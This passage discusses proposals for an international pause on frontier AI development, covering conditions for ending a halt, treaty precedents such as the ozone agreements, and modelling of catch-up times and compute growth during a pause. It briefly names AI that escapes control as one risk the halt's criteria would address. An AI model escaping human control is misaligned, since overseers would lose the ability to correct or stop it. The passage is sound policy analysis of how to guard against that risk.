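A temporary halt could easily become permanent, which is another of Bostrom's worries, or collapse as soon as one country lost patience. Finke asks what conditions should end a halt. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, including the Montreal Protocol and several arms agreements, sets criteria for deciding when its goal has been met. Most instead set out how a country may leave. Finke compares several possible conditions, including the following.

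| Condition for easing the halt | Does it track the real danger? | Is it easy to check? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Poorly | Yes |
| No serious AI accidents during the halt | Partly | Yes |
| Progress in safety research and in society's defences | Well | Partly |
| A single worldwide AI project replaces the competing ones | Partly | Yes |

A halt that passed without disaster would be weak evidence of safety, because the halt itself would have kept more dangerous systems from being built. Progress in safety is the best measure, but experts disagree on how much is enough. Finke therefore proposes a five-year halt in which a new organisation would work out the criteria. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If governments could not agree on the criteria by then, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. In extraordinary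 circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a leading data centre has been built so far.

Finke's plan borrows from the ozone treaties but reverses their order. In 1985 governments agreed to study the ozone layer and left binding limits until later. Finke would impose limits first and then study how to lift them, because there might not be time to study AI before limiting it.

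Five years may be too long for an agreement that limits training while the supply of chips keeps growing. In the main version of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with the leading one at the start of a joint pause, but less than six months after two years. The two countries would have to hold a review within about 19 months of the start to keep the agreement from breaking down, or within just over two years if both also do safety research.

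Chips that sat idle during a halt would also speed up progress afterward, which would shorten the delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates the delay for a laboratory whose computing power keeps growing during a pause. If that power doubles every year, a one-year pause delays a milestone that was a year away by only about seven months, and one that was two years away by about four. Some researchers fear that the faster progress would leave less time to notice problems. According to the paper, though, it can also help if the danger comes from the time a laboratory spends at each dangerous level, because the laboratory would pass through the later levels more quickly.

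Governments that want a five-year halt would therefore probably have to limit the production of new chips too, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. That would make the halt more expensive for everyone who uses AI for harmless purposes.
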